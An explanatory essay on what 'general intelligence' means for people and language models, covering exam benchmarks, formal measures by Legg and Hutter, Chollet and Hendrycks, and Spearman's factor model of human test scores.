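# General intelligence as range and adaptation, and what exam results show about people and about language models

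## What does "general intelligence" mean in the argument about AI?

In arguments about artificial intelligence (AI), general intelligence usually means the ability to perform well across a range of tasks and to adapt to different contexts. The definition is loose, with no fixed list of tasks and no threshold. People apply it to humans, other animals and machines, and lately mostly to large language models (LLMs), which power chatbots such as ChatGPT. LLMs have earned high marks in exams that universities and professions set for people. Most employers would expect a person with those marks to be good at many things the exams left out. People disagree about whether to expect the same of an LLM.

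The term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) caught on in the late 1990s and early 2000s among computer scientists who thought their field had narrowed to single tasks. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, gives this history in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* She names Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, as the sort of project these researchers were reacting against. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, remembers the term as a put-down of everyone with more limited aims. In both accounts, "general" meant unlike narrow systems such as Deep Blue. While every existing system was narrow, nobody had to specify how general a system must be to qualify.

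### Range and adaptation

The two clauses of the loose definition describe different properties, range and adaptation. Range is how many kinds of task a system can do, and how well. Adaptation is coping with a context that training or experience did not prepare the system for.

A pocket calculator beats any human at arithmetic but has almost no range. Chess programs are similarly narrow. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) observe in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that the best chess program could not find its way to city hall, and that a self-driving car with a chessboard in front of its camera could not submit a valid move. These machines also don't adapt, so they are easy to classify as lacking general intelligence.

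A reference library is a harder case. Suppose an automated system took a question and returned the right passage from the library's books. Its range would be enormous, since the books cover tax law, tropical medicine and roof repair, and it would get full marks on an exam drawn from them. But it couldn't adapt at all, and would return nothing useful for a problem that no book covers.

Suppose a competent adult moves to a country whose language she does not speak. In the first week she cannot read her lease and may fail to buy a bus ticket. A test of her range there that week would give a poor result. A year later she has regained most of that range, though nobody taught her each task separately.

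Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two writers on the dangers of advanced AI, make a related point in *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*. They imagine that Alice and Beth have each moved to a new town. Alice memorises the routes to the hardware store, the grocery and her office, while Beth studies a map. Alice may well be faster on her own routes, but Beth can drive anywhere, avoid rush-hour traffic, and perhaps even lay out the streets of another town. A test made up of Alice's three routes would favour Alice. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that we should ask how much a system learns, rather than how much it knows.

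François Chollet, an AI researcher, also defines intelligence almost entirely as adaptation. In 2024 he described it to Communications of the ACM as efficiently acquiring skills that training did not prepare a system for, and said that LLMs had no ability to adapt at all. Someone can accept his definition and still want to test his claim about LLMs.

Being able to do a wide range of things is different from being able to do hard things. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, treat generality as comprehensive performance up to some level of difficulty, and capability as a separate quantity. They applied both measures to humans, other animals and AI systems, and found that the two need not go together in an individual. For example, a ten-year-old who manages nearly every easy task is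 general in this sense without being very capable.

### More general than a chimpanzee

Yudkowsky and Soares treat general intelligence as a matter of degree, not as the ability to do everything. Humans are far more general than Deep Blue, even though they cannot learn to play chess as well as the best programs. Deep Blue could not play checkers, whereas a variant of the first algorithm to master the board game Go broke records in chess and also excelled at Atari video games, though it still could not fetch milk from the store. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they cannot define generality formally, because they have no way to quantify the tasks and environments involved.

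Yudkowsky gave an earlier version of the idea in *Artificial General Intelligence*, an encyclopedia entry last updated in 2017. He wrote that an AGI would have some form of the more widely applicable intelligence that separates humans from chimpanzees. Bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct, while a human can look at both and imagine a dam with a honeycomb structure. A companion entry, *general intelligence*, distinguishes "general" from "human-level". Evolution also equipped people for running, throwing stones and outwitting one another. A machine might lack many of these abilities and be weaker than a person overall, but still be general.

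Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, told Scientific American that there is no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural, because different problems need different abilities, and those abilities can conflict. Young children, for example, learn quickly and flexibly but are poor long-term planners. In reply to arguments of this type, *general intelligence* argues that how much more humans can learn than chimpanzees can still be remarkable even though nothing is perfectly general.

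That reply seems right about humans and chimpanzees, because humans are ahead on nearly everything anyone would think to list. It helps much less when a system is far ahead of people on some tasks and far behind on others. The comparison then depends on how much each task counts, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that any weighting is arbitrary. For any scoring model that places a system at one level of general intelligence, there is another model, about as plausible, that places it at a quite different level.

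### What the definition leaves open

AGI once covered anything a human could do, including making coffee and fixing a car, according to Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*. When robots lagged behind, most of the field narrowed the definition to what a person can do at a computer, and more recently to "economically valuable" tasks.

The required level of performance also varies. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has written of systems that *outperform* humans at most economically valuable work. Google DeepMind, a rival laboratory, refers to AI that is *at least as capable as* humans at most cognitive tasks.

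Definitions of general intelligence also differ in which humans they compare a machine to. *A Definition of AGI* uses a well-educated adult. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a scale of AGI levels and rated ChatGPT as "emerging AGI", meaning that it was equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person at a wide range of non-physical tasks. They did not specify the tasks, or how many a system must do to count as general. Others mean a machine that matches the best expert in every field at once, a standard no human has ever met. The same LLM could draft a contract better than the average adult, worse than a contract lawyer, and much worse than a lawyer, an accountant and an engineer working together.

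Many good concepts are vague. A man 1.8 metres tall is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of vagueness explains that no further investigation will settle the question. Doctors work without an agreed checklist for "healthy". The best example is life, for which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Life* reports perhaps thousands of competing definitions and no prospect of consensus. NASA's working definition, a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution, might include viruses and exclude mules. Biologists can work without a settled definition because most of what they study is nowhere near the borderline.

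Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy, accepts all this but thinks AGI is no longer useful as a fuzzy concept, because such concepts help when what they describe is far away. She argued in 2026 that today's systems already meet some people's definitions of AGI and fall well short of others'. She notes that serious people had announced its arrival in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others still put it a decade or more off. Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argue in *Nature* that it has arrived, according to Erika Johnson's summary for the University of California. Someone who shares their view and someone who doesn't might agree about every test score and every mistake and still disagree about whether a system is AGI.

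Philosophers call this a verbal dispute. In the classic example, which Chalmers's *Verbal Disputes* takes from William James, a man circles a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them, and people disagree about whether he goes round the squirrel. Once they distinguish two senses of "go round", they have nothing left to argue about. Chalmers recommends banning the disputed word and seeing whether any disagreement survives. Here, the two people could drop "generally intelligent" and ask whether a certain model could do a junior lawyer's work for a month without help. If they still disagree, they have a real question that somebody could test.

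Togelius (2025), in *Stop talking about AGI, it's lazy and misleading*, would give up the term altogether, and so would Toner, but the argument doesn't require going that far. People can use the loose definition to decide what evidence to look for, namely broad performance and the ability to cope with the unfamiliar. To judge whether something is generally intelligent, they also need to specify the tasks, the standard and the comparison group.

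### Language models, benchmarks and exams

Developers first train an LLM on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4 first learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in documents from the internet and from licensed collections. OpenAI then adjusted it by reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that uses people's judgements of a model's answers to steer later ones. This second stage hardly affected exam results. On multiple-choice questions, the model did about equally well, on average, before and after it. OpenAI also listed among GPT-4's limitations that it "does not learn from experience", which bears directly on adaptation.

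Researchers compare LLMs using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark's makers normally offer it as a measure of something broader. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, gives the example of GSM8K. It asks a model to solve grade-school arithmetic word problems, counts only exact matches as correct, and uses the score as a measure of "multi-step mathematical reasoning". The gap between solving these problems and having that broader ability is easy to overlook. About 78% of the articles in the review defined what they were measuring, and nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% of the articles offered evidence that the benchmark measured what its makers intended.

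Human exams were a natural source for benchmarks, since the questions and millions of human scores already existed. In Bean and colleagues' sample, 38% of benchmarks drew on human exams and other pre-existing sources. The best-known case became the American bar exam, which most states require people to pass to practise law. In *GPT Takes the Bar Exam*, Bommarito and Katz (2022) gave GPT-3.5 a complete practice version of the multiple-choice part. It got 50.3% right, against 25% for guessing, and reached a passing rate in two subjects, evidence and torts. They predicted that an LLM would pass that part in the near future.

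Three months later, OpenAI published GPT-4's results on a long list of exams. The scores are now out of date, but they did much to establish the habit of describing LLMs by the exams they pass. The selection below includes OpenAI's estimates of where each model would rank among human test-takers.

| Exam | GPT-3.5 (percentile) | GPT-4 (percentile) |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam | about 10th | about 90th |
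| LSAT (law school admission) | about 40th | about 88th |
| GRE Verbal (graduate admission) | about 63rd | about 99th |
| GRE Writing | about 54th | about 54th |
| AP Biology (advanced high school) | 62nd–85th | 85th–100th |
| AP English Literature | 8th–22nd | 8th–22nd |
| AMC 10 (school mathematics contest) | 10th–19th | 6th–12th |
| AMC 12 (the same, for older pupils) | 4th–8th | 45th–66th |
| Codeforces (programming contests) | below 5th | below 5th |

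OpenAI did not train GPT-4 specifically for these exams. It found that the model's training data included a minority of the questions, so it scored each exam with and without those questions and reported the lower result.

GPT-4's bar exam result got the headlines, but its results across exams are odder and would be surprising for a single student. It ranked near the top in GRE Verbal and near the bottom in English literature. It also did better in the mathematics contest for older pupils than in the one for younger pupils, although OpenAI had to extrapolate the percentiles for both contests.

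Even the 90th percentile depended on the comparison group. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) describes a reanalysis by Martinez, who put GPT-4 at the 68th percentile of people taking the exam in July and the 45th percentile of qualified attorneys. On the written parts, which are closer to what lawyers produce, it scored at the 15th percentile of attorneys.

### From a pass to a general ability

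A score means nothing by itself, as No More Marking's *What is the right way of assessing AI?* insists; what matters is the inference someone draws from it. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) recommends writing that inference out, together with the conditions that each step needs. For exams and LLMs, the exam inference runs like this:

1. The system passed the exam.
2. Passing shows that the system has an underlying ability, such as legal reasoning.
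3. That ability carries over to tasks the exam did not contain.
4. So the system can do those tasks.

Step 1 is usually documented, but step 2 can fail even when the marks are genuine. Examiners disqualify a candidate who saw the exam paper the night before, because her marks no longer show what she can do. The automated library would earn full marks without any legal reasoning.

Critics challenged step 3 as soon as GPT-4's results came out. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, pointed out that lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions, and that the exam overemphasizes subject knowledge, which is where LLMs are strong. Mitchell likewise told Scientific American that a machine with a certain score will not necessarily be able to do what a human with that score could do.

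How much skill carries over from one task to another depends on how similar the tasks are underneath. *general intelligence* gives an example of each extreme. Anyone who can drive a blue car can drive a red one. But playing Go better than any human turned out to require no general ability, contrary to some serious predictions. Going from bar exam questions to legal practice lies somewhere between the two, and nobody can tell where by looking at the questions.

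Step 4 also depends on the assumption that the new task requires only the tested ability. Advising a client also requires finding out what the client has left unsaid, and a model could reason well about law but be poor at that. If any of these steps fails, the conclusion is unsupported, though it may still be true. The direct way to find out whether the model can do the work is to test it on that work.

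## Can the loose definition be made precise?

Several researchers have tried to replace the loose definition with a formula or a checklist. Each had to decide which tasks count, how much weight to give each one, and whether a system gets credit for learning or only for performing. They decided differently, so a system can rank high under one definition and low under another.

### Reward in every possible environment

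In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) condensed ten definitions from psychologists into one: an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that acts, such as a person, a dog or a program, and the environment is whatever it acts on. On each turn, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action.

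In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show, sees how they land, and wins a dollar if it was right. With fair coins, it should always guess one. If the coins are heavily biased, a good agent notices after a while and changes its guess. Legg and Hutter think that almost any game, puzzle or test fits this format. Their formula adds up an agent's results across all of them:

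$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

- $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is the "universal intelligence" of the agent $\pi$.
- $\mu$ is one environment, and $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
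- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit. A 10-bit environment has a weight of about a thousandth, and a 20-bit one about a millionth.

This makes range as wide as possible. The agent also has to adapt, because it doesn't know which environment it is in and must find out while it is already earning or missing rewards. One sample environment rewards an agent for alternating between two actions, and each reward is half the previous one. An agent that takes five rounds to spot the pattern has missed about 97% of the total reward.

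Legg and Hutter compare Deep Blue with a very simple learner, which keeps a table of what it saw, what it did and what reward followed, and usually repeats whatever has worked best. The simple learner has higher universal intelligence because it picks up easy patterns in a vast number of environments, though it is hopeless at chess. Deep Blue does very well at chess, but chess is a complicated environment with a tiny weight in the measure, and Deep Blue does badly everywhere else.

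Nobody can calculate these scores exactly, because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable. To be sure that a program is the shortest, you would have to run every shorter one and check that none does the same job. Some of those programs run forever, and no general method can identify them in advance. Legg and Hutter reply that they are offering a definition, not a practical test. Mathematicians likewise define a random sequence as one without any regularity, although no set of tests could check for every regularity.

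That reply seems fair, but the weights are a bigger problem. Infinitely many environments cannot all count equally, so Legg and Hutter had to favour some, and they gave simpler ones more weight, citing Occam's razor. An intelligent person asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10, even though a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this appeal to Occam's razor as a basis for the definition.

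Even someone who accepts Legg and Hutter's measure has to choose a programming language, since the length of the shortest program depends on the language. Switching languages changes the complexity of any environment by at most a fixed number of bits, which Legg and Hutter expected to be small for reasonable choices. But each bit of difference doubles or halves an environment's weight. In a language where a single bit stands for the whole game of chess, chess would have a weight of one half, and Deep Blue would outscore the simple learner. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter criticised Hutter's own definition, concluding that the measure is "entirely subjective" because it depends on this choice.

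The weights also shrink the range that the formula covers in practice. According to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but an agent's score depends almost entirely on those with 100 bits or fewer.

### Efficiency in acquiring new skills

Legg and Hutter ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult, because the child learns faster while the adult can do more. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its initial knowledge and its experience. By that definition, the child might well be more intelligent.

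Chollet avoids measuring skill directly because developers can raise it by building in their own knowledge of the task or by adding training data. He describes a lookup table that stores a huge number of situations from a video game, with the right action for each. In a new situation, it finds the most similar stored one and copies its action. With unlimited data, the table could master the game without getting any better at generalising.

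His real example is OpenAI Five, a program that beat top human players at the video game Dota 2 after training on 45,000 years of play. It could play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions took only days to find reliable ways to beat it.

People are not born knowing chess, and they have at most a lifetime to practise it. So if a person plays chess well, Chollet argues, we can safely assume that she used a general ability to learn it, and that the same ability would help her learn other things. We cannot assume this about a machine, which may play well because it was given knowledge of chess or far more practice than a person could have.

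His formula for the intelligence of a system over a chosen scope of tasks is:

$$I = \underset{T \in \text{scope}}{\text{Avg}} \left[ \omega_T\, \theta_T \sum_{C} P_C \, \frac{GD}{P + E} \right]$$

Here $T$ is a task, $\theta_T$ the level of skill that counts as solving it, and $\omega_T$ the value that someone places on solving it. $C$ is a course of training that gets the system to that level, and $P_C$ is the probability of that course. The fraction at the end contains the main idea:

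- $P$, for priors, is the share of the solution that was already in the system before training.
- $E$, for experience, is the amount of relevant new information that the system received in training, measured on the same scale.
- $GD$, for generalisation difficulty, runs from 0 to 1. It is the share of the solution still missing from the original system and from the simplest program that would have got everything right in training.

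If the training already covers everything in the test, $GD$ is zero and the task adds nothing to the system's intelligence, however well the system does.

These quantities also depend on shortest programs, so they too are uncomputable, and Chollet hopes only for approximations. As a practical test he made a set of puzzles called ARC. Each one shows about three examples of how a coloured grid changes, and the test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. (In 2026, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the third version of ARC with the standard software around it and 99.9% with a special adapter.)

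Adaptation is therefore central to this definition, while range depends on the scope someone chooses. Chollet admits that this choice is entirely subjective. He uses the tasks that matter to humans because they are the only ones we can currently assess in a meaningful way.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, doubts that our broad everyday notion of intelligence reduces to this kind of efficiency, but accepts that efficiency is one sign of it. The doubt seems justified, because a 70-year-old judge may take months to get used to new software and still handle a difficult case better than any of her colleagues. Most people would call her intelligent because of what she can do now.

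### Success up to a level of difficulty

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, whose separation of generality from capability came up earlier, turned both into numbers. They start by giving each task a difficulty, $h$. The number can come from the task itself, such as how much working memory it requires, or from how many test-takers fail it. They then plot the system's success rate $\psi(h)$ at each level of difficulty. Capability is the area under the curve:

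$$\Psi = \int_0^\infty \psi(h)\, dh$$

Generality depends on the curve's shape. A perfectly general system succeeds at everything up to some level and fails at everything beyond it. To measure how far a system is from this pattern, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues take the average difficulty of the tasks it solved, $H$, and calculate a spread, $S$. Generality, $\Gamma$, is the inverse of the spread:

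$$S = \sqrt{\Psi\,(2H - \Psi)}, \qquad \Gamma = \frac{1}{S}$$

On a test with difficulties from 0 to 10, Anna solves everything up to 5 and nothing harder. Her capability is 5 and the average difficulty of her successes is 2.5, so her spread is zero and her generality is infinite. Ben solves half the tasks at every level, for example all the verbal ones and none of the spatial ones. His capability is also 5, but the average difficulty of his successes is 5, so his spread is 5 and his generality is 0.2. If the test has the same number of tasks at each level, Anna and Ben get the same total mark.

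This is the most useful of the formulas for describing range, because people can calculate it. The result depends heavily on the scale of difficulty, though. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers is hard for a person and trivial for a calculator. If difficulty means difficulty for people, a machine that manages a hard proof but miscounts the chairs in a photograph will have low generality. The same results might look orderly on a scale based on what is hard for the machine.

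The method does not have to measure adaptation. It could be applied to learning tasks, but Hernández-Orallo and colleagues tested only skills that their subjects already had. The automated library would therefore count as perfectly general if it held the answer to every question up to some level of difficulty.

In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) propose measuring generality instead of intelligence. They argue that intelligence tests for AI assume both that some fixed set of tasks can represent intelligence and that the scores reflect a real property. They would drop both assumptions and measure average performance over the whole range of tasks.

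In one thought experiment, three engineers each try to build a robot that can play handball, badminton and polo. The first optimises for all three sports and succeeds. The second optimises only for handball and badminton, and the robot fails at polo. The third looks for an underlying "athletic intelligence" and also fails, because the three sports make incompatible demands. But the third engineer fails only because the example is set up so that no common ability exists. People's scores on different mental tests do correlate, so whether real tasks have something in common is a question for research.

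Dhar and colleagues also report that models with higher ARC scores do not reliably do better on LMArena, where people vote for the model they prefer. That is a good reason not to choose a chatbot by its ARC score, but it does little to settle whether intelligence is real, since voters may like an answer for many reasons.

Their proposal also has the problem of weights. An average over all tasks requires a probability for each task, and somebody has to choose those probabilities, as Legg and Hutter had to choose theirs.

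They also give a second formula for generality, which they trace to Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, though it works differently. It gives a higher score when a system's successes cluster more closely around their average difficulty. Anna scores about 0.3 on this formula. A prodigy who solves every task between difficulty 9 and 10 but fails all the easier ones scores about 3.5, more than ten times as high as Anna. The 2021 formula gives the prodigy about 0.24 and is the better one to use.

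### A list of human abilities

*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors, uses a list of tasks rather than a formula. The list is based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which psychologists developed from about a century of test results. They used factor analysis, a statistical method that groups together tests on which the same people tend to do well. The theory arranges abilities in a tree, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing below it, and many narrow abilities below those.

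Hendrycks and his co-authors derived ten broad abilities from the theory and made each worth 10 points out of 100. A system with 100 points counts as an AGI. They scored GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
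| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around flights and a meeting | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a short list of words in order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall what you discussed yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognise a shape after rotation | 0 | 4 |
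| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Read, copy and react quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The zeros for memory storage mean that neither model could learn something one day and remember it the next. Users get around this by giving a model everything it needs, such as an entire codebase, with each request. *A Definition of AGI* calls such workarounds "capability contortions" and warns that they can make a system seem more general than it is.

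This definition is mostly about range. One item, called "adaptation", requires working out an unstated sorting rule from feedback on right and wrong answers. It is worth 1 point out of 100, which GPT-5 did not get. Memory storage is worth another 10, so a system that could neither adapt in this way nor store memories could still score 89. The automated library could get many points for knowledge.

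Hendrycks and his co-authors acknowledge that the equal weights are a choice. If memory storage were worth half the total and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would drop from 57% to about 32%. They also warn that the total can mislead, since a system that scored 90% with no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing all ten scores. Yet their follow-up article in AI Frontiers, *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, describes GPT-5 as roughly halfway to AGI. That would be right only if every point were about equally hard to gain, and the missing points may be the hardest.

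The scores on the *A Definition of AGI* website are now old, since they cover only GPT-4 and GPT-5 and OpenAI has released newer models. Anyone may score a model, because the definition describes the tasks without setting fixed questions. The lack of fixed questions makes it harder for a company to train a model for the test, but it also means two graders may reach different totals.

### Two systems ranked in opposite orders

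Suppose we have two systems, Wide and Quick. Wide does as well as an educated adult in seven of the ten areas on Hendrycks's list, but must play a new card game thousands of times to learn it. Quick can only play card games, but it plays a new one well after twenty rounds.

On Hendrycks's definition, Wide scores 70%. Quick might get full marks for on-the-spot reasoning if the graders were generous, which would give it 10%.

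Chollet allows a comparison only on tasks that both systems can learn, and here that means card games. Say that both reach the same level in a new game, that the game has a generalisation difficulty of 0.5, and that each system started with priors of 0.2. Quick needed experience of 0.8 and Wide needed 3.8. Setting the value and the skill level at 1, the formula gives:

- Quick: 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.5
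- Wide: 0.5 / (0.2 + 3.8) = 0.125

So Quick is four times as intelligent as Wide on Chollet's definition, and has a seventh of Wide's score on Hendrycks's.

If we ignore Chollet's rule about shared tasks and use a scope of ten equally valuable kinds of task, including card games, the ranking reverses, even though the formula and both systems stay the same. Wide can learn all ten, each as slowly as it learned card games, so its average is still 0.125. Quick gets 0.5 for card games and zero for the other nine, so its average is 0.05.

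An employer could choose between Wide and Quick without settling which definition is right. Wide is the obvious choice for a job with many familiar duties, while Quick would be better for a job in which the rules of a card game change every week.

### Is human intelligence general?

All these attempts treat humans as at least fairly general. But Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University, says that human intelligence is specialised and that general intelligence does not exist.

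Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied in December 2025 that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. No finite system can be best at everything, but Hassabis called brains "extremely general" and argued that they could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

In February 2026, LeCun and three co-authors replied in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026) that what a brain could do with unlimited time and memory is irrelevant. They argue that people, with the limited time, memory and attention they have, can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems, and feel general because they cannot see their blind spots. Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest chess player ever, who would lose to a program that is not very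 hard to write. They conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards.

They are right about unlimited resources. An ordinary laptop with unlimited time and memory could also compute anything computable, but nobody calls it generally intelligent for that reason.

The Carlsen example is weaker. It shows that human chess ability has a low ceiling, but not that human ability is narrow. People can learn chess, along with thousands of other things that evolution never prepared them for.

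Chollet has better evidence that human intelligence is specialised. People are almost perfect at finding the shortest route through a small number of points on a map, but when asked for the longest route they do worse than one of the simplest methods a computer could use. They also cope well with puzzles in two dimensions, much less well in three, and hardly at all in four. Chollet concludes that human intelligence is general only "in a limited sense", and compares it to the human body, which can climb Everest and swim the Channel but would not survive on most of the planets.

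Much of this dispute is about words. LeCun and Hassabis agree that people can learn a remarkable variety of things, but not everything. They disagree about which problems to count. If every possible problem counts equally, people can solve almost none of them, but nearly all of those problems have no pattern and nobody will ever need to solve them. If only problems that arise in human life count, people do very well, which is expected because humans picked the problems.

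Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing the goal of AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence". A system would have it if it could learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans can do, and could also do useful things that humans cannot. They would measure progress by how fast a system adapts to new tasks. They reject most rival definitions. They object to Hendrycks's because it takes humans as the model of generality, and to Legg and Hutter's because no finite system could do well in all computable environments. The second objection is mistaken, because Legg and Hutter's formula ranks systems without requiring any of them to do well everywhere.

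Their proposal puts adaptation first, as Chollet's does, and limits range to "important" tasks without specifying which tasks those are. Two laboratories could therefore measure the speed of adaptation perfectly and still disagree about whose system was ahead, because one had tested drug design and the other household repairs.

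## Why does a good exam result tell us about a person's other abilities?

People argued about whether exam results show a person's other abilities long before language models existed. At the start of the twentieth century, critics of public examinations complained that high marks in Greek syntax were no test of whether a man could command troops or administer a province. The English psychologist Charles Spearman thought he could answer them by calculating how closely each exam tracked general intelligence, and then how much a given post depended on general intelligence rather than on honesty, zeal or physique.

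### Spearman's pupils

Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, compared how pupils at a preparatory school ranked in their lessons, in music, and in telling apart two nearly identical tones. He calculated a correlation for each pair of rankings. A correlation is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly, 0 when they are unrelated, and negative when pupils who do well on one tend to do badly on the other.

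| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

All fifteen correlations are positive. Musical talent even went together with classics more closely than with an ear for pitch.

Scores on different mental tests all correlate positively across the people tested, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. Spearman's evidence for it was thin. His main series had only 22 pupils, and a much larger programme of laboratory tests on students at Columbia University had found an average correlation of just 0.09 between tests. But later research supported him. According to Kyllonen's *Taxonomy of cognitive abilities and measures for assessing artificial intelligence*, all the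 main models of human ability now include the positive manifold, among them one that John Carroll built by reanalysing 460 datasets from almost a century of testing. In PISA, an international programme of school tests, scores in mathematics, science, verbal skills and problem-solving correlate at 0.8 to 0.9.

Exceptions are normal even when a correlation is high. The best musician in Spearman's school was far from the top intellectually, and Spearman pointed out that a correlation lets you calculate how common such pupils should be.

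He also saw that raw correlations are too low, because every mark is partly luck. To demonstrate this, he had a man and a woman shoot at the same series of numbered bands on a target. The numbers they hit correlated at only 0.52, because neither was a perfect shot. The man's hits in one round correlated with his hits in another at 0.74, and the woman's at 0.36. Dividing 0.52 by √(0.74 × 0.36) gives almost exactly 1, the true correlation between the bands the two were aiming at.

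Spearman applied the same correction to his pupils. He concluded that even slightly dissimilar intellectual activities correlate only because they draw on one common function, which he called general intelligence. He estimated that common sense depended on it more than mathematics did. But a child's rank in the arithmetic class was a better guide to general intelligence than an adult's impression of how bright the child was, because the school could measure arithmetic more accurately. Greater accuracy is still a good reason to prefer an exam to an interview.

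### The one-factor model

Spearman's idea is easy to write as a formula. A person's score on test $i$ is:

$$z_i = \lambda_i\, g + s_i$$

- $z_i$ is the score, in standard deviations above or below the average. (The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread. About two-thirds of people are within one of the average.)
- $g$ is the person's position on the general factor, on the same scale.
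- $\lambda_i$ is the test's loading, which is how strongly its scores depend on $g$.
- $s_i$ is everything specific to that test, such as knowledge of its subject, practice with its format, and luck on the day.

If the specific parts of two tests are unrelated, the correlation between the tests is the product of their loadings on $g$. Two tests that each have a loading of 0.7 therefore correlate at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49.

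Suppose a candidate scores two standard deviations above average on one of these tests, which puts her in about the top 2%. Some of her lead is probably specific to that test, so the best estimate of her $g$ is 0.7 × 2 = 1.4. Only $g$ carries over to the other test, so the best estimate of her score there is 0.7 × 1.4 = 0.98, about one standard deviation above average, or roughly the top 16%. If scores follow a bell curve, she has about a 13% chance of doing worse than the average person on the second test.

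Several exams are much better evidence than one. If she scores two standard deviations above average on four different tests with this loading, the best estimate for a fifth rises to about 1.6, because she is unlikely to have been lucky or specially prepared every time.

A loading of 0.7 is realistic. It means that $g$ accounts for 49% of the variation in scores (0.7 squared). Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021), in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, say that $g$ usually accounts for 40–60% of the variation in intelligence test scores. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), part of the debate over whether AI models have a general factor of their own, gives the same range for people.

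Spearman's own data showed that the model is too simple in one respect. He compared two kinds of Latin exercise with two kinds of French exercise and found that, after correcting for error, what the Latin exercises shared overlapped by only 74% with what the French exercises shared. The rest was specific to each language. Later psychologists found many such clusters of related tasks, which is why the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory includes broad abilities as well as $g$. An exam result therefore predicts performance on similar tasks better than performance on very different ones.

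### What causes the correlations?

Correlations alone don't show what causes them. Chollet compares $g$ to physical fitness. If a large group of people ran, swam, did sit-ups and threw basketballs, their results would all correlate, and we could summarise them in a single fitness factor. But fitness seems to come from many things that depend on one another, such as lungs, muscles and age, and no single organ produces it.

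Spearman took $g$ to be a single capacity, a kind of mental energy. Arthur Jensen called it a biologically based variable, and other researchers have equated it with mental speed or working memory. On this view $g$ is like temperature. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, imagine reading a set of mediocre thermometers in many places. The readings would correlate, and a factor analysis would find one factor, which would be the real temperature that caused them all. They object that a century of research has produced no agreement on what the real cause is in the case of $g$.

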